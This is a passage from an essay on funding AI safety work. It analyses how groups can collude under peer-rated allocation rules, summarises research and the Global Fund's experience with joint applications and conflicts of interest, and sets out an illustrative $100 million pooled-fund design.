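| A rates B twice as highly as C and D | $250,000 | $292,700 | $228,600 | $228,600 |
| A and B do this for each other | $292,700 | $292,700 | $207,300 | $207,300 |
| A and B rate each other 100 times as highly | $439,500 | $439,500 | $60,500 | $60,500 |

A gains nothing by praising B if B doesn't praise A, as the second row shows. But if B praises A in return, both gain at the expense of C and D, and by exaggerating enough they can take 88% of the money. The working paper recommends using the median opinion as a defence, since one absurd report hardly moves it. With four groups, however, the allocator has at most two opinions on any pair, and the median of two numbers is their average, so the defence needs more than four groups.

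The rule doesn't work with only three groups, because only one group is left to compare each pair. Suppose A says that B deserves twice as much as C, B says that C deserves twice as much as A, and C says that A deserves twice as much as B. No division fits all three reports, and the only impartial rule that follows the groups' reports when they agree would give each group 29% of the pool and leave 14% unspent.

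The rule also assumes that groups care only about their own share, but AI advocacy groups also care who else gets money. A group that wants to halt AI development might give the lowest possible score to a rival that favours voluntary standards, without expecting anything in return. The website Spliddit has let people use a version of the rule to divide credit for joint work, but no AI funding pool appears to have tried it.

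UKRI's measures include more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants review one another's proposals. This saves the funder from having to find reviewers but lets applicants mark down their competitors. A funder can avoid that by splitting applicants into two groups with separate budgets and having each group review the other's proposals.

In *From funding agencies to scientific agency* (2014), Johan Bollen and colleagues suggested abolishing grant proposals. Every researcher would receive the same base sum each year and pass on a fixed fraction of everything received to other researchers. With a base of $100,000 and a fraction of one half, a researcher who gets $200,000 from colleagues has $300,000, keeps $150,000 and passes on $150,000. A researcher who gets nothing from colleagues keeps $50,000. Their simulation assumed that scientists would give money to the people they cite,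 and it produced a distribution much like the existing one for American grants.

That is encouraging only if existing grants go to the right people. Favours are a problem here too, because two researchers who give only to each other would each eventually receive $200,000 a year and keep $100,000, twice what an isolated researcher keeps. Bollen and colleagues would forbid gifts to close collaborators and colleagues at the same institution. So many people in AI safety have worked together that this ban might exclude most of those qualified to judge. Paying the base sum also requires a fixed list of members, and someone would have to decide that an advocacy group's cause deserves money before adding the group to it.

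### Joint applications and the Global Fund

A pool can require groups to apply together. If ten groups form five pairs to compete for a $1 million grant, total spending on proposals falls from $900,000 to $800,000, as long as each pair acts as one. If the partners will split the grant and each decides alone how much to do, spending falls to $400,000, because each leaves part of the writing to the other. This free riding accounts for the larger saving, and it may make the proposals worse.

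Partners may also join a project only to qualify for the grant. For *Funding incentives, collaborative dynamics and scientific productivity* (2009), Daniela Defazio, Andy Lockett and Mike Wright followed 296 researchers in 39 EU-funded networks. Working together did not noticeably raise the researchers' output during the grant, but it did afterwards. Perhaps the partners needed years to learn how to work together, or perhaps only the useful partnerships survived.

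The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria has combined joint applications with seats for recipients since 2002. Its money comes mainly from governments. Each country that applies must set up a country coordinating mechanism, a committee that writes a single request, nominates organisations to manage the grants and oversees their work. Its members include government officials, charities, people living with the diseases, businesses, religious groups, academics, foreign donors and UN agencies. Each constituency outside government must choose its own members, so that ministers can't appoint friendly charities.

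At first countries competed for money in rounds. Since 2014 the fund has told each country in advance roughly how much it can receive, based on its burden of disease and its income. This largely ended competition between countries, but not competition within each country over who would manage the money.

The fund's first five-year evaluation, completed in 2009, found that the committees had brought partners together to write proposals but had done much less afterwards. Committees were unsure what overseeing a grant involved, and many hardly did it. A 2016 audit by the fund's inspector general still found weak oversight. Cooperation was strongest when partners could get money only through a joint request, and it faded once the committee had divided the money.

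Conflicts of interest were hard to avoid because the people who knew most about a disease usually worked for organisations that wanted the grants. A health ministry might chair the committee, propose itself as the main recipient and oversee its own performance. Charities on the committee could win contracts from that ministry and hesitate to criticise it. The fund now requires each committee to have a conflict-of-interest policy under which members stand aside when the committee discusses their own organisation. In a small country, this can leave few members who understand the subject.

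Neil Spicer and colleagues interviewed people in seven countries for *National and subnational HIV/AIDS coordination* (2010). They found that HIV/AIDS coordination committees had brought in charities that governments used to ignore, but officials often dominated the committees, and some charities felt they were there for show. Anuj Kapilashrami and Barbara McPake found in *Transforming governance or reinforcing hierarchies and competition* (2013) that talk of partnership in India hid rivalry among organisations for money and position. None of these studies could compare a country with a similar one that had no committee, so the rivalry might have been worse without one.

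Seats on the board gave recipients a say but did not make them allies. A health ministry and a patients' group at least both wanted fewer deaths from malaria. A committee that included both PauseAI and a lobby group for national AI standards might not even agree on a request.

### A worked design for $100 million

The following design is an illustration with invented amounts, and nobody has tested it as a whole. The pool would spend $100 million over five years, with different rules for different work because no single rule suits both a laboratory and a campaign.

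| Work | Money | Who pays | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research that everyone can use | $40 million | Labs and governments | Reviewers fund the clear winners and draw lots where scores overlap |
| Tests of labs' models | $20 million | Labs and governments | Random assignment of evaluators, flat fees, repeats of one test in five |
| Advocacy | $20 million | Foundations | Five-year unrestricted grants, with each foundation directing its own share |
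| New groups of either kind | $10 million | Foundations | Lottery above a quality bar |
| Help that groups gave one another | $5 million | Foundations | Impartial division by the recipients |
| Running costs | $5 million | Foundations | Fixed budget |

The research money would pay for 80 grants of $500,000 each. Applicants would first send two pages, and only shortlisted applicants would write more. Recipients would have to publish their methods, so that the pool pays for public goods and leaves private safeguards to the labs. The testing money would pay for 40 tests at $400,000 each and eight repeats, on the model of the Gujarat experiment.

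Ten advocacy groups would get $400,000 a year. The first grants would run for one to five years, so that two places reopen every year. Because each foundation directs its own share, a majority couldn't exclude groups that want a halt or groups that want lighter rules. A hundred new groups would get $100,000 each, enough to build the record they need to compete for larger grants.

The $5 million for mutual help is the most experimental part. Once a year, panels of ten recipients would report which of the others had shared data, drafts or contacts, and the impartial rule would divide $1 million according to the median opinion. This rewards cooperation after the rest of the money has been divided, the stage at which the Global Fund's committees lost interest. The sum is small to limit the damage from trading favours.

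Labs would pay nothing towards advocacy, and no contributor could supply more than a quarter of the money for any kind of work, so no recipient would depend on a single contributor. People who work for a lab or a recipient couldn't vote on grants. Anyone who holds shares in an AI company, or has worked for an applicant in the past three years, couldn't take part in decisions that affect that company or applicant. Evaluators couldn't sell other services to the labs they test. Recipients could advise on priorities in public but would have no seat on the body that decides the amounts. The founding agreement would name a successor in case the administrator closes, and the successor couldn't be an association of labs.

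Even with separate accounts, labs' money can still indirectly support campaigns. If labs pay for research that foundations used to fund, the foundations can spend more on campaigns, and a critic could fairly say that the labs made those campaigns possible.

The weakest assumption is that contributors will agree to this design. They would have to deposit five years' money before the first grant and then give up most of their say in who gets it. Labs have so far kept their largest commitments under their own control, and a foundation may not want its name beside that of a company its recipients are campaigning against. If the labs offered only half the money unless they could choose the evaluators, the pool should accept half, use it for research, and drop the tests, because labs can already buy tests from evaluators they choose.
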